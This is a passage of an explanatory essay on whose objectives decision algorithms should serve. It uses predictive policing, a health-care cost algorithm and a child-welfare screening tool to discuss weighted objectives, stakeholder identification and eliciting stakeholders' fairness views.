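# Whose objectives should a decision algorithm serve? Identifying stakeholders and weighing their conflicting aims

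## Where value choices enter a decision algorithm

A decision algorithm turns recorded facts about a person into a score, ranking or recommendation that someone uses to decide what to do about that person. Courts use these algorithms to choose which defendants to hold before trial, hospitals to choose which patients get extra nursing, and child-welfare offices to choose which reports to investigate. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, trace statistical models in criminal justice back to the 1920s. More than 66 million people live in places that use the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, reports in *UK over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* that prison and probation services in England and Wales score more than 1,300 people a day for their risk of reoffending.

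Every decision algorithm has an objective function, the quantity its builders set it to maximize or minimize. Someone has to choose that quantity, and stakeholders often want different things from the algorithm. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the algorithm affects or who can affect the algorithm.

A decision system is a model together with the rule, the people and the action that turn its output into a decision about someone. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) uses the example of a child-welfare office to show why the distinction between model and system matters. The office adopted a model that was more accurate than its existing practice, but caseworkers overrode it more often than the evidence justified.

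### A city tool for scoring potential offenders

Imagine a city whose police department commissions a tool to find potential offenders. The tool uses each person's age, past arrests and past injuries from violence to estimate their chance of committing serious violence in the next 18 months. The people with the highest scores get a visit from an officer and a social worker, who offer help with work or drug treatment and deliver a warning. The scores also go into a file that prosecutors can open.

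The city is invented, but Chicago ran a similar system from 2012 to 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes models that estimated whether a person would become "party to violence", as shooter or victim, within 18 months. By July 2018 the department had scores for 399,412 people.

Someone's aims enter the imagined tool at eight points at least.

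| Choice | Setting in the city tool | What someone else might want |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Find people who may commit serious violence | Find people who may get shot, or find dangerous places |
| Predicted outcome | Serious violence within 18 months | Becoming a victim; benefiting from help |
| Measure that stands in for it | A new arrest | A conviction, or a hospital record |
| Data | Police records of people with a recent arrest | Victims' records as well, or far fewer records |
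| Errors tolerated | Missing an offender counts as worse than a wrong flag | The reverse |
| Cut-off | The 500 highest scores | A shorter list |
| Limits | Race is not an input | A cap on wrong flags in any one district |
| Action | A visit, plus a note to prosecutors | The visit alone |

People tend to argue least about the choice of problem. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) sorts predictive policing into forecasts of places and forecasts of people. Either could serve the aim of fewer shootings, but they burden different residents, because a forecast of places sends a patrol to a street corner while a forecast of people gives a named person a score. Britain's Ministry of Justice started with forecasts of people. In 2021 the then Prime Minister asked it whether better data sharing with the police would improve predictions of serious violence by people on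 probation. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* rejected the project outright and called for spending on welfare services instead.

The British team defined the outcome to be predicted in a separate document. The Ministry of Justice's *Target variable definition* counts 58 of the 1,644 offence types in the probation database as "homicide". These include near-misses such as grievous bodily harm, intentional strangulation and arson endangering life. The definition excludes most deaths caused by driving, on the ground that the typical offender is different and including them would make a future model less accurate. That is an odd reason to leave out a death if the aim is to protect the public. The document also lists causing death by aggravated vehicle taking both as an exclusion and as one of the 58 included offences. Police, probation staff, policy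 officials and analysts settled the definition among themselves.

The breadth of the definition makes a large difference to what the model predicts. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), the study that came out of this work, puts homicides in England and Wales at about 600 a year, but estimates more than 4,600 convictions a year under its own "homicide-like" definition. Most of the violence such a model predicts is therefore non-fatal.

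The next choice is how to measure crime. Databases record what police and courts noticed and wrote down, not crimes themselves. Several of the inputs to Chicago's algorithm counted arrests, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General objected that they treated the arrested person as guilty. A person's score stayed higher after an arrest even if the police released them without charge or a court acquitted them.

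Chicago's models scored everyone who had been arrested at least once in the previous four years and nobody else. A driver arrested for speeding might therefore have a score, while someone who had been shot but not arrested had none. The police department said this was because victims, unlike arrestees, had no unique identifier in its records. This is a serious gap in a tool partly meant to find future victims, and it seems to have resulted from how the department kept its records rather than from a judgment about who deserved help.

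Past decisions shape the data too. Osoba and colleagues point to simulations in which models trained on discovered crime send police back to where they already look, which reinforces the pattern. The opposite distortion is also possible, because an officer's prediction may change the outcome it concerns. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) had to correct for this in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*. If a high score leads to protection that works, the violence never happens, and the correct warning is recorded as a mistake.

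The cut-off turns a score into a recommendation. Ludwig and Mullainathan call choosing it a normative policy judgment, and report that sometimes a government agency makes that choice, sometimes the builders alone, and sometimes the two together. Builders can also adopt a cut-off from an earlier tool. Setchi and colleagues chose theirs to match the ministry's existing tool, which makes the two easier to compare but also keeps the older judgment in place. Limits rule out some designs no matter how well they perform. A city might refuse to use race or health records, or insist on a model that officials can explain.

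The last value choice is what action to take on a score, and this is where Chicago's system is hardest to defend. The same score could help put a person forward for a programme that connected people to social services or for one whose purpose was enhanced prosecution. Even the social services programme carried a legal risk, because under the department's own order, people who received a notification could face harsher charging decisions if police arrested them again. From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports. A mother who wanted her son on the list for the job training could not have known whether his score would be used to help him or to prosecute him.

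### Writing the choices as a sum

A decision algorithm can wrongly flag a person (a false positive) or wrongly leave a person unflagged (a false negative). How much harm each error does depends on the action that follows. A wrongly flagged family has an awkward half-hour if the only result is a visit, but may lose years if a prosecutor acts on the score.

The simplest way to put several outcomes into one objective function is a weighted sum:

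J = w₁O₁ + w₂O₂ + … + wₙOₙ

Each O is a measurable outcome, such as the number of false positives, and its weight w is how much that outcome counts. If every outcome is a harm, the designer looks for the smallest J.

An invented example shows how the weights can change which design is better. Suppose the city scores 10,000 people, of whom 200 will commit serious violence. Design A flags 500 people and catches 100 of the 200, which leaves 400 false positives and 100 false negatives. Design B flags 200 people and catches 60, which leaves 140 false positives and 140 false negatives. If every error counts as one, J is 500 for A and 280 for B, so B is better. If a missed offender counts ten times as much as a wrong flag, J is 1,400 for A and 1,540 for B, so A is better. The two designs tie when a missed offender counts 6.5 times as much as a wrong flag. Facts about the 10,000 people can't determine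 whether the city should set the weight above or below 6.5, and counting all errors equally is also a choice of weights.

An outcome left out of the sum has a weight of zero. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the resulting problem omitted payoff bias. The algorithm predicts one outcome but the decision-maker cares about several, so a design that looks better on the predicted outcome may be worse on the rest. In the city, the 400 people wrongly visited under design A may stop calling the police when they need help, but this cannot affect J unless someone measures it.

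The sum also assumes that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another, which some people deny. Someone who thinks that no number of prevented assaults justifies punishing a person for a crime not yet committed will reject any finite weight on that harm and ask for a limit on it instead.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of a choice like this going wrong comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers use to pick patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex needs extra attention from dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the algorithm ranks patients. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients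 at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The stated goal was to predict health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Although sicker people cost more, American health care spends about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper cites barriers such as transport and time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. An accurate forecast of cost therefore ranks a Black patient below a White patient who is just as ill.

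Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse results on blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney tests. The researchers then simulated a fairer ranking by swapping healthier White patients just above the line for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

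This could happen without anyone intending it. Race was not an input, and predicting cost was standard in the industry and defensible, because the programmes exist partly to save money. But the objective function included the payer's aim and left out that of sick patients who generate small bills. Even the payer may not have got what it wanted. Care management works mostly by preventing emergencies, and it raises some other costs, such as those of primary care, so a payer who cared only about money might have done better to predict avoidable costs.

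The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting an index that combined health with cost, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. The index is a weighted objective, so someone had to decide how much health and cost should each count.

The repair did not change another assumption health systems make, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. That may be roughly true of nursing, but it is less obvious for the city tool, where a visit may be least likely to influence the person with the highest score.

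### Why accuracy does not settle it

One response is to build several models and keep the most accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, each on a different outcome. The table shows what share of each outcome fell among the patients each algorithm ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
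|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three algorithms is the most accurate at predicting the outcome its builders trained it to predict, so accuracy alone cannot settle the original disagreement about which outcome to predict. Performance differs by only a few percentage points in each column, while the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles. A team that looked only at predictive quality would have had little reason to notice that its choice of algorithm affected which patients were selected.

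The original algorithm would have passed a test against its own standard, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995.

Accuracy can mislead when the outcome is rare, even if everyone agrees on which outcome to predict. In the invented city, a tool that flags nobody is right about 9,800 of 10,000 people, more than either design A or design B. In the British study, 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women went on to commit serious violence, so predicting that nobody would do so would be right for more than 95% of the men. Setchi and colleagues used a measure on which such a blanket prediction earns no credit, and they say that no one can predict such an offence with high certainty.

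Accuracy still matters, because a better model of an agreed outcome can reduce both false positives and false negatives, which leaves stakeholders less to disagree about.

### Value conflicts, factual disputes and divided minds

A value conflict exists when no available design gives every stakeholder their most preferred outcome. Whether there is a conflict therefore depends on which designs are available. If residents object to the city tool only because prosecutors can see the scores, blocking prosecutors' access may end the conflict without any change to the model.

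Many disputes that look like value conflicts are partly about facts. Whether local police records would improve the British predictions was a factual question, and Setchi and colleagues found no evidence of a significant improvement, though they had local records for only 8.7% of the people in the study. Statewatch had also objected to the police data shared for the project, which covered victims and witnesses as well as suspects and included markers for mental health, addiction and disability. Its claim that the models would be biased against racialised and low-income communities was factual, and more testing could help assess it. Its objection that using such sensitive data is intrusive would remain even if the markers predicted violence very well.

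One way to tell a disagreement about values from one about facts is to suppose that both sides accept the same numbers and ask whether they still disagree. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, does this with COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that its false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice the rate for White defendants. Narayanan asks whether using the tool would be just if this disparity did not exist. Some critics would still say no, because locking people up for what they might do fails to treat them as responsible agents. Narayanan does not take a side on that objection, but argues that it is separate from the one about error rates.

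A single person can also hold conflicting values. At sentencing, a judge may care about the risk of reoffending and also about culpability, remorse and what the crime deserves. A resident of the imagined city may have a neighbour who was shot and a brother on the list. Such people have to decide how to weigh their own values, and more reflection or a clearer question may help them. Neither will settle a conflict between the police chief and the brother, who may each be clear about what they want. Osoba and colleagues see no guarantee that a system's stakeholders share one controlling value, and when they do not, someone has to find a way to combine their preferences.

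## Identifying who has a stake

Before anyone can combine stakeholders' preferences, someone has to list the stakeholders. In the imagined city, the police department would probably do this. Its first draft would name the people it already talks to, such as prosecutors, the mayor's office and the software supplier. Management scholars, software designers and planners have developed procedures for making a better list. These procedures differ on who belongs on it, and they differ most on the person being scored.

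### From a definition to a ranking

The usual two-sided definition of a stakeholder comes from R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984), a book for company managers. A manager using this definition starts from the organisation's objectives, lists everyone who could help or obstruct them, and then adds everyone who stands to gain or lose.

In the city, those who could help or obstruct the tool include the council that pays for it, the supplier that builds it and the officers who may ignore it. Those who stand to gain or lose include the people with scores, their families, victims of violence and the neighbours who see the police car outside. The list is long and unranked. It also starts from the department's objective, which is awkward when people disagree about that objective. A resident who would prefer the city to forecast dangerous places instead of scoring people is listed only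 as someone who might obstruct the tool.

A manager with many stakeholders and little time will want to rank them. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) proposed sorting stakeholders by three attributes. Power is the ability to impose one's will on others, legitimacy is having a claim that others accept as proper, and urgency is having a claim that cannot wait. Managers give the most attention to groups with all three attributes and the least to groups with only one. Sorting this way reduces a long list like Freeman's to a short, ranked one.

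The police chief has all three attributes, and so does the council in the week after a shooting. A group of bereaved parents has a legitimate and urgent claim but little power, at least until a newspaper takes up its cause. A man with a high score has an urgent claim, because an officer may come to his door next week, but he has no power over the department. His rank therefore depends on whether the officials doing the sorting think a suspected future attacker has a legitimate claim. If they don't, he has only one attribute and they leave him off the short list. He may not know he has a score, in which case he can't press his claim.

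This is a plausible account of whom managers notice, but using it to decide whom they should notice gives more influence to people who are already influential.

A fourth attribute, harm, partly fixes this problem. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) takes it from earlier work on AI projects and defines it as how badly a project could damage a stakeholder's interests. The paper applies all four attributes to risk scores for Indian prisoners awaiting trial, and treats a group with at least two attributes as important. The prisoners qualify because the scores could harm them directly and their claim is urgent, so civil society groups able to represent them belong on the list. Judges and experts in prediction belong there too. By the same test, the man in the city belongs on the list even if the police deny that his claim is legitimate.

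Jauhar and colleagues admit that judging whether a stakeholder is powerful, legitimate or urgent is subjective, and that the agency running a project has the authority to decide. They suggest that statutes could define the stakeholders instead, and some laws already require agencies to list the people a system may affect. They also expect powerful stakeholders to get into the process whatever the criteria. If they are right, a sorting procedure is mainly useful for finding the people who would otherwise be left out.

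The list can also change from one decision to the next. Jauhar and colleagues favour an hourglass shape, with many kinds of people involved when the agency chooses the problem and again when the system is in use, and mostly technical experts in between. This saves the agency from having to teach everyone statistics. But the middle stage includes the choice of inputs, where they say much of the bias gets in. They would make an exception for a non-expert with an important objection. Whether the city should count arrests that ended without a charge is a choice of inputs, and someone with such an arrest on file may know things about it that an analyst does not.

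### People who never use the system

Value sensitive design, an approach to building technology that considers human values from the outset, sorts stakeholders by their contact with the system rather than by their influence. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006), in *Value Sensitive Design*, define direct stakeholders as people who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as people who are affected by the system but never interact with it. In their standard example, the computerised medical record, designers considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but thought too little about patients' privacy. Designers still make such omissions. For example, the team behind a food-donation algorithm left out the food banks' clients.

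The procedure starts from a proposed technology and the setting in which people will use it. The designer lists the direct and indirect stakeholders, divides them into subgroups, and writes down how each subgroup could gain or lose. The designer then matches each gain or loss to a value (an unwanted disclosure, for example, to privacy) and looks for conflicts between the values. The resulting map shows benefits and harms but does not rank their importance. Seniority does not affect where someone appears on it. A records clerk who has to enter arrests all day is a direct stakeholder, even if the clerk has no say over whether the department uses the tool.

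In the city, the analysts, officers, social workers and prosecutors are direct stakeholders. The people with scores are indirect stakeholders, as are their families, victims and neighbours. The word "indirect" is unfortunate, since the effects on these people can be as direct as a police officer coming to their door. But the category is useful because it helps designers notice people who are affected by the system but don't use it.

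A case study in *Value Sensitive Design* resembles the city tool. In an office with no outside window, a display showed the plaza outside. The researchers studied both the office workers who enjoyed the view and the passers-by who appeared in it. A designer who had asked only the office workers would have learned a good deal about how the display affected their mood, but very little about how passers-by felt about being watched.

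### Asking where the boundary lies

A manager or designer carries out all of these procedures from inside the project. Werner Ulrich's critical systems heuristics is a set of twelve questions that people outside the project can use as well. *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) groups the questions under four headings: motivation, control, knowledge and legitimacy. Nine questions concern the people involved in a system. The last three concern people whom the system harms without involving them, including the question of who represents their interests as a "witness".

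The user answers each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. Ulrich and Reynolds suggest that beginners start with the intended beneficiaries and then work through control, knowledge and legitimacy. Many people find it easier to start with how things ought to be. The table applies six of the twelve questions to the city tool, with one imaginary resident's answers in the right-hand column.

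| Question | How things are | How one resident thinks they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Possible victims, and prosecutors who gain a file | Possible victims, and the people who get a visit |
| What counts as success? | Correct predictions of arrest | Fewer shootings and fewer young people in prison |
| Who decides? | The police department | A public board with residents on it |
| Whose knowledge counts? | That of analysts and officers | Also that of youth workers and people who have left gangs |
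| Who speaks for those harmed but not involved? | Nobody | A defence lawyer and the parent of someone with a score |
| How can they escape the system's view of them? | They have no way to contest a score | They can see the score and ask for its removal |

Another resident might fill in the right-hand column differently, and a police officer might dispute the middle one. Comparing the answers helps people see why they misunderstand each other. For example, two people arguing about whether the tool "works" may have different answers to the question about success.

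The twelve questions are meant to expose a boundary that someone has already drawn, often without noticing. Ulrich and Reynolds warn against using them to set one, so they will not produce a final list. According to i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022), choosing a boundary is a matter of legitimacy rather than validity. Because no analyst can prove that the city has the right list, the city can only choose one by a process that people have reason to accept.

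The method is useful to outsiders. Ulrich and Reynolds helped test it in Guyana with Makushi communities, who are affected by many land-use projects but not involved in them. In the city, a tenants' association could send all twelve questions to the police department and publish the replies. The department would find it hard to justify leaving the question about witnesses blank.

### What each group may seek and fear

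The next table combines these methods for the city tool. It keeps the groups that a ranking by power would drop and separates past victims from possible ones.

| Stakeholder | Contact with the tool | Outcome sought | Outcome feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential offenders | Indirect | Help with work or treatment, or being left alone | A wrong flag, or a harsher charge because of a score |
| Their families | Indirect | A relative who stays alive and out of prison | Loss of the relative or his income; police attention to the household |
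| Past victims | Indirect | Safety from the same attacker, and perhaps punishment | A second attack, or a high score because of their own injuries |
| Possible victims | Indirect | An attack that never happens | An offender whom the tool misses |
| Neighbourhood residents | Indirect | Fewer shootings and fair treatment | More police stops and a bad name for the area |
| Police | Direct | Less violence with the staff they have | Blame for a missed killer; a tool that ignores what officers know |
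| Courts and prosecutors | Direct | Reliable and relevant information | A decision that rests on a score nobody can examine |
| City government | Direct, if officials use its reports | Less crime, and spending it can defend | A scandal or a lawsuit |
| Taxpayers | Indirect | Lower costs from violence and prison | Paying for a tool that fails |

These entries are guesses for the people concerned to correct, but even they show that the risks fall unevenly. If the tool misses someone who goes on to kill, the victim's family suffers the loss and the police face bad press. The harm from a wrong flag falls almost entirely on the person flagged and his family, and few other people hear of it. A department that consults only itself therefore has a reason to worry more about missed offenders than about wrong flags.

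Different groups also raise different concerns. Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, built a program that maps crime hotspots and interviewed 60 people in Milwaukee after they had tried it. The 39 community members questioned the motive for having such a tool. The 14 technical experts pointed out how much the results depended on an analyst's choices. The seven law enforcement participants suggested ways to make the program fit their work, where district boundaries and the relationships between crimes mattered.

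The police participants also often accepted the first map they saw, while members of the other two groups were more inclined to change the settings and make new maps. There were only seven police participants, and a map of places differs from a score for a person. But a city that consulted only them would have received sensible advice on improving the program and might never have heard the case against building it.

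### How far the list should extend

The procedures so far help identify the people a system affects, but they don't explain why those people should have a say. Political philosophers justify this with the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. People are rarely as careful with others' interests as with their own, and burdening someone without hearing them treats their interests as if they did not matter. Having a say could mean having a vote, a seat on a board, or a chance to object before the decision is made.

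Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), argues that the principle of including everyone whose interests are affected extends much further than most of its supporters expect. He begins by observing that a democratic group can't settle who its members are by voting, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Membership needs some other basis, and Goodin thinks affected interests provide the best one.

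A group cannot choose its participants by first identifying the people its decision will actually affect, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who takes part. Goodin would instead include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Since a group can also choose which questions to take up, this means everyone who could be affected by any possible outcome of any question that might reach its agenda. He concludes that nearly everyone in the world would have a claim to a say in nearly everything.

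The city can apply the first part of this argument without consulting everyone in the world. Forecasts about places burden different residents than scores for individuals do, and a new drug clinic would affect its patients. If the department lists stakeholders only for the design it prefers, it will leave out the people whom an unbuilt clinic would have treated. The city should therefore list the stakeholders for every design it is seriously considering before it rejects any of those designs.

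Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a claim to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband matters a great deal to all four, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Some interests also seem to give a person no say. A man who plans to shoot a rival has an interest in the tool failing to identify him, but few people would think the city must take account of that interest. The city should still take account of his interest in fair treatment. Applying the all-affected principle therefore requires judging which interests are legitimate, and the same judgment could exclude the man with the high score from the short list.

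*Value Sensitive Design* acknowledges that in some projects every human being could probably count as an indirect stakeholder. As a rule of thumb, it gives priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. This is a reasonable way to keep the list manageable, but it does not settle how to compare the people on it. In the city, the list would include both the 500 people who may get a visit and the many thousands who would pay for it.

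A rival view, often called the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people who are bound by a decision or against whom an authority may enforce it. Its supporters reason that an authority owes a special justification to the people it commands, which it doesn't owe to people who are only affected by the consequences.

Who has a claim in the city depends on what counts as subjection. On a narrow reading, the people with scores have the strongest claim, because officers warn them and prosecutors may charge them more severely. This reverses the ranking by power. The narrow reading also excludes possible victims, since the tool demands nothing of them, but it is hard to accept that someone who may be shot has no claim to a say about a tool for preventing shootings. On a broader reading, everyone who lives under the police department's authority has a claim, including children and foreign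 residents who cannot vote in city elections. People outside the city have none, even if the violence regularly reaches them.

The city could use the principle of affected interests to decide whom to hear, and the principle of subjection to decide who gets further protections, such as the right to see a score and contest it. Possible victims would then have a say in the design, and people who are scored would have both a say and these protections.

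### Speaking for people who cannot speak

Some people belong on the list of stakeholders even though they can't take part. Interaction Institute's *Be Aware of Boundaries* expands Ulrich's question about witnesses to ask who argues the case of those who cannot speak for themselves, including future generations and non-human nature. For children and for elderly people with limited cognitive competency, *Value Sensitive Design* recommends choosing representatives from the group itself where possible and relying on advocates where it is not.

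Emergency medicine for children is a hard case. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that use video and sound from resuscitations to document treatment and assess the medical team. The child cannot agree to the recording. The parents are in acute distress and the staff are trying to keep the child alive, so a consent form signed at that moment would mean little. A hospital may also use the same recording to review the case, train staff and develop an algorithm, and consent to one use does not cover the others.

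Under one proposal, the hospital would start recording on its own authority and contact the family within 48 hours. The family could then allow or refuse each use separately, and the most restrictive setting would apply until they did. The bodies that govern such systems should include parent representatives, experts in the ethics of children's medicine and, where appropriate, young people as advocates.

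This gives the parents a real choice, but the child might not have made the same one. De Masi and colleagues imagine a three-year-old who discovers at eighteen that a company trained a commercial system on footage of the resuscitation. A parent may have agreed out of gratitude to the hospital. The clinicians have their own interests too. In one survey the paper cites, about half of physicians opposed recording clinical encounters, and they mentioned fear of lawsuits. These interests are a good reason to consult clinicians but also a reason not to let them speak for the child.

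De Masi and colleagues argue from existing research and do not test their proposals. They call for interviews at several hospitals and for pilot studies. They do cite an earlier review of value sensitive design in medical AI as evidence that the problem is widespread. Only nine of the 819 articles screened for that review engaged meaningfully with the approach.

Several groups in the city need a spokesperson. Some people with scores are teenagers, some are in jail, and some don't know they have a score. Others know but would not criticise the police at a meeting the police organised. A defence lawyers' association or a youth organisation could speak for many of them. Jauhar and colleagues note that officials and politicians may also be legitimate proxies for marginalised groups, but a council member who campaigned for the tool would be a poor choice here.

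Possible victims are harder to represent because nobody can identify them in advance, and a person the tool saves from an attack may never find out. Past victims are the natural spokespeople because they know what violence does to a life, but they may reasonably want their attackers punished, while possible victims have more to gain from prevention. If a visit prevents more violence than a prosecution does, a past victim who argues for prosecution is not speaking for possible victims on that point.

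A city can at least ask who chose a spokesperson and whether those people can replace them, how the spokesperson finds out what the people they represent want, and whether the spokesperson gains from one of the designs. A charity that hopes to win the contract for the job programme may understand potential offenders very well, but it also has a reason to favour a long list of people to visit.

### One person with several stakes

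A table of groups makes each group look more united and more separate from the others than it is. *Value Sensitive Design* points out that one person can belong to several groups. An urban planner who uses a simulation to evaluate transport plans for the area where they live is a direct stakeholder as a user of the simulation and an indirect one as a resident. Personas, the imaginary typical users whom designers invent to think through a product, raise the same problems. They tend to produce stereotypes, and a designer who ties each persona to one group will miss the people who belong to two.

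In Chicago, one person can belong to stakeholder groups that seem opposed. The tool raises a person's score for past injuries from violence, so being a victim makes someone more likely to appear as a potential offender. The city's models did not try to separate potential victims from potential offenders. A young man with a high score may want protection from the people who shot him and also want the police to leave him alone.

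Members of the same family can also want different things. Suppose a man with a high score has hit his partner before. The table lists her with his family, as someone who wants him to stay out of prison, but she is also one of the people he is most likely to hurt. She may want the visit because it could stop him, or dread it because he might blame her. She may also depend on his wages. His mother, in the same row, may want prosecutors never to see the score, while his partner may want them to see it at once. If the city invites "a family representative" and the mother comes, the city may never hear from the partner.

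A workable test for splitting a group is whether its members would choose differently among the designs under consideration. Splitting groups over every disagreement would leave a list of individuals, so families who disagree only about the colour of the leaflet can share a row. The mother and the partner need separate rows, because the mother would block prosecutors' access to the scores and the partner might insist on it. The city should also interview them separately, since the partner may not be able to say what she wants with his family in the room.

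## Finding out what each group wants

Once the city has listed the stakeholders, it can still only guess what they want, and wrong guesses can make a tool fail even when its designers believe it is fair. *Soliciting Stakeholders’ Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tool for setting school start times in Boston. Its designers wanted to cut the cost of buses, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of different age groups. They overlooked how the new times would affect families with children at several schools, especially poorer parents with inflexible working hours. The tool failed for lack of support. Talking to a few of those parents would probably have revealed the problem.

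### From a complaint to a requirement

Researchers can use several methods to learn people's aims in their own words. An interview lets one person talk at length and in private. In a workshop, people can react to one another, though the confident ones may do most of the talking. A scenario is a short invented story that makes an abstract choice concrete, such as a story about a nephew whose score rises after someone shoots him. In a think-aloud session, a person uses a model or a mock-up while saying whatever comes to mind, so the researcher hears the reasons for their choices.

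People in these sessions rarely ask for something a programmer can build. Someone who says "I want to be treated fairly" has named a value, but a value alone is often not enough to decide what to do. *Algorithms and values in justice and security* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2020) describes how designers can link a value to a norm, which is a rule about how to act, and then to a design requirement. The table applies these steps to four remarks that people in the imagined city might make.

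| Remark | Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They dropped the charge and I still have a score." | Fairness | An arrest without a charge should not count against anyone | The model ignores arrests that ended without a charge |
| "If this is help, why can the prosecutor read it?" | Privacy | Officials should not use an offer of help to punish someone | Prosecutors cannot open the file |
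| "Nobody told us he was in danger." | Safety | The city should warn people who may be shot | A second model predicts who may become a victim |
| "I'm not knocking on that door alone." | Safety | No officer should make a visit alone | Every visit needs two people, which limits the number of visits |

Every step involves a choice. The last two remarks both concern safety, but they lead to unrelated requirements that compete for the same budget. The first norm would also allow the city to drop arrests from the model. The designer should therefore ask the person who made each remark whether the resulting requirement would solve the problem.

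### Inspecting a model for child-abuse reports

Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used an algorithm to help screen calls about suspected child abuse. It calculates a score from government records on the child, the parents and the alleged perpetrator, including past contact with child welfare, criminal history and use of public assistance. A call screener sees the score and decides whether to open an investigation. Like the city tool, it can lead to an official visiting someone who never asked for help.

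Cheng and colleagues wanted to find out what people would consider fair in such a tool, so they built a program with three screens. They filled it with synthetic cases modelled on the county's data and reduced the score to "high risk" or "low risk". The first screen was a bar chart of how well the algorithm performed for different groups, with menus for choosing the groups and the measure of performance. The second put two cases side by side, with the facts the algorithm used about each. The third plotted every case as a dot, placed according to its similarity to one reference case. The program calculated the distance between cases p and q as

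d(p, q) = √( Σ wᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² )

Here i runs over the recorded features, such as the child's age, and wᵢ is the weight the user gives to feature i. A user who sets the weight on race to zero treats two families that differ only in race as the same.

The researchers held 90-minute video calls with four parents and eight social-work students. Five of the students had experience as social workers. All 12 participants thought aloud as they worked through the screens.

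Participants first compared 14 fixed pairs of cases without seeing the algorithm's predictions, which might have swayed them. The first pairs differed in only one feature, and later pairs in two or more. For each pair, participants could give both cases the same priority, put one first, or decline to choose. The researchers also asked whether a fair algorithm should follow each of three rules, and repeated the question for the child's age, the child's gender, the family's race, its use of public assistance and the perpetrator's gender. Participants then looked at random pairs with the predictions visible and pointed out any unfair treatment. Finally, they used the third screen to set how much each feature should count.

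| Rule | Support | A participant's reason for it | A participant's reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates: false positives and false negatives are as common in one group as in another | 66.7% | Accuracy should be high and even | Nobody should make the algorithm worse for one group to match another |
| Equal flag rates: the algorithm calls the same share of each group high-risk | 43.3% | Similar rates are a good goal | Some groups may face more risk |
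| Blindness: the algorithm does not use the attribute | 41.7% | Using race leaves room for racism | A child too young to talk is at greater risk |

The preference for equal error rates was slight, with support from eight of 12 participants (66.7%). If they had been a random sample, true support could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. Participants also generally disliked the obvious way to equalise the rates, which is to accept more errors in the group the algorithm serves best. One was content to do this. Another wanted the highest accuracy for the largest groups, and a third wanted it for children who aren't white, believing they were at more risk. The city also can't assume the result applies to its own case, because an earlier public survey about criminal risk and skin cancer found that equal flag rates came closest to people's idea of fairness.

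The 12 participants agreed little about individual cases. They were unanimous on only one of the 14 pairs, in which one case involved a more serious allegation. In another pair, all but one put the family with more earlier reports first. At least ten wanted equal priority for cases that differed only in race or only in gender. But when the cases differed only in the child's age, six put the younger child first and five treated the children equally. On another pair, participants split five to four to three.

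These disagreements occurred among parents and among social workers, and the pattern of answers did not differ between the two groups. A designer who had recorded only one position for each group would have found no conflict.

The recordings of participants thinking aloud also showed that they had understood the questions differently, which the percentages alone could not reveal. When the researchers asked about equal flag rates, some people considered whether equal rates would be enough to make an algorithm fair, while others considered whether a fair algorithm must have them, or whether someone should force it to. One participant thought similar rates would be ideal but answered no, because an algorithm could be fair without them. The 43.3% figure therefore combines answers to several questions. Some participants also called a single prediction unfair when they meant that it was wrong.

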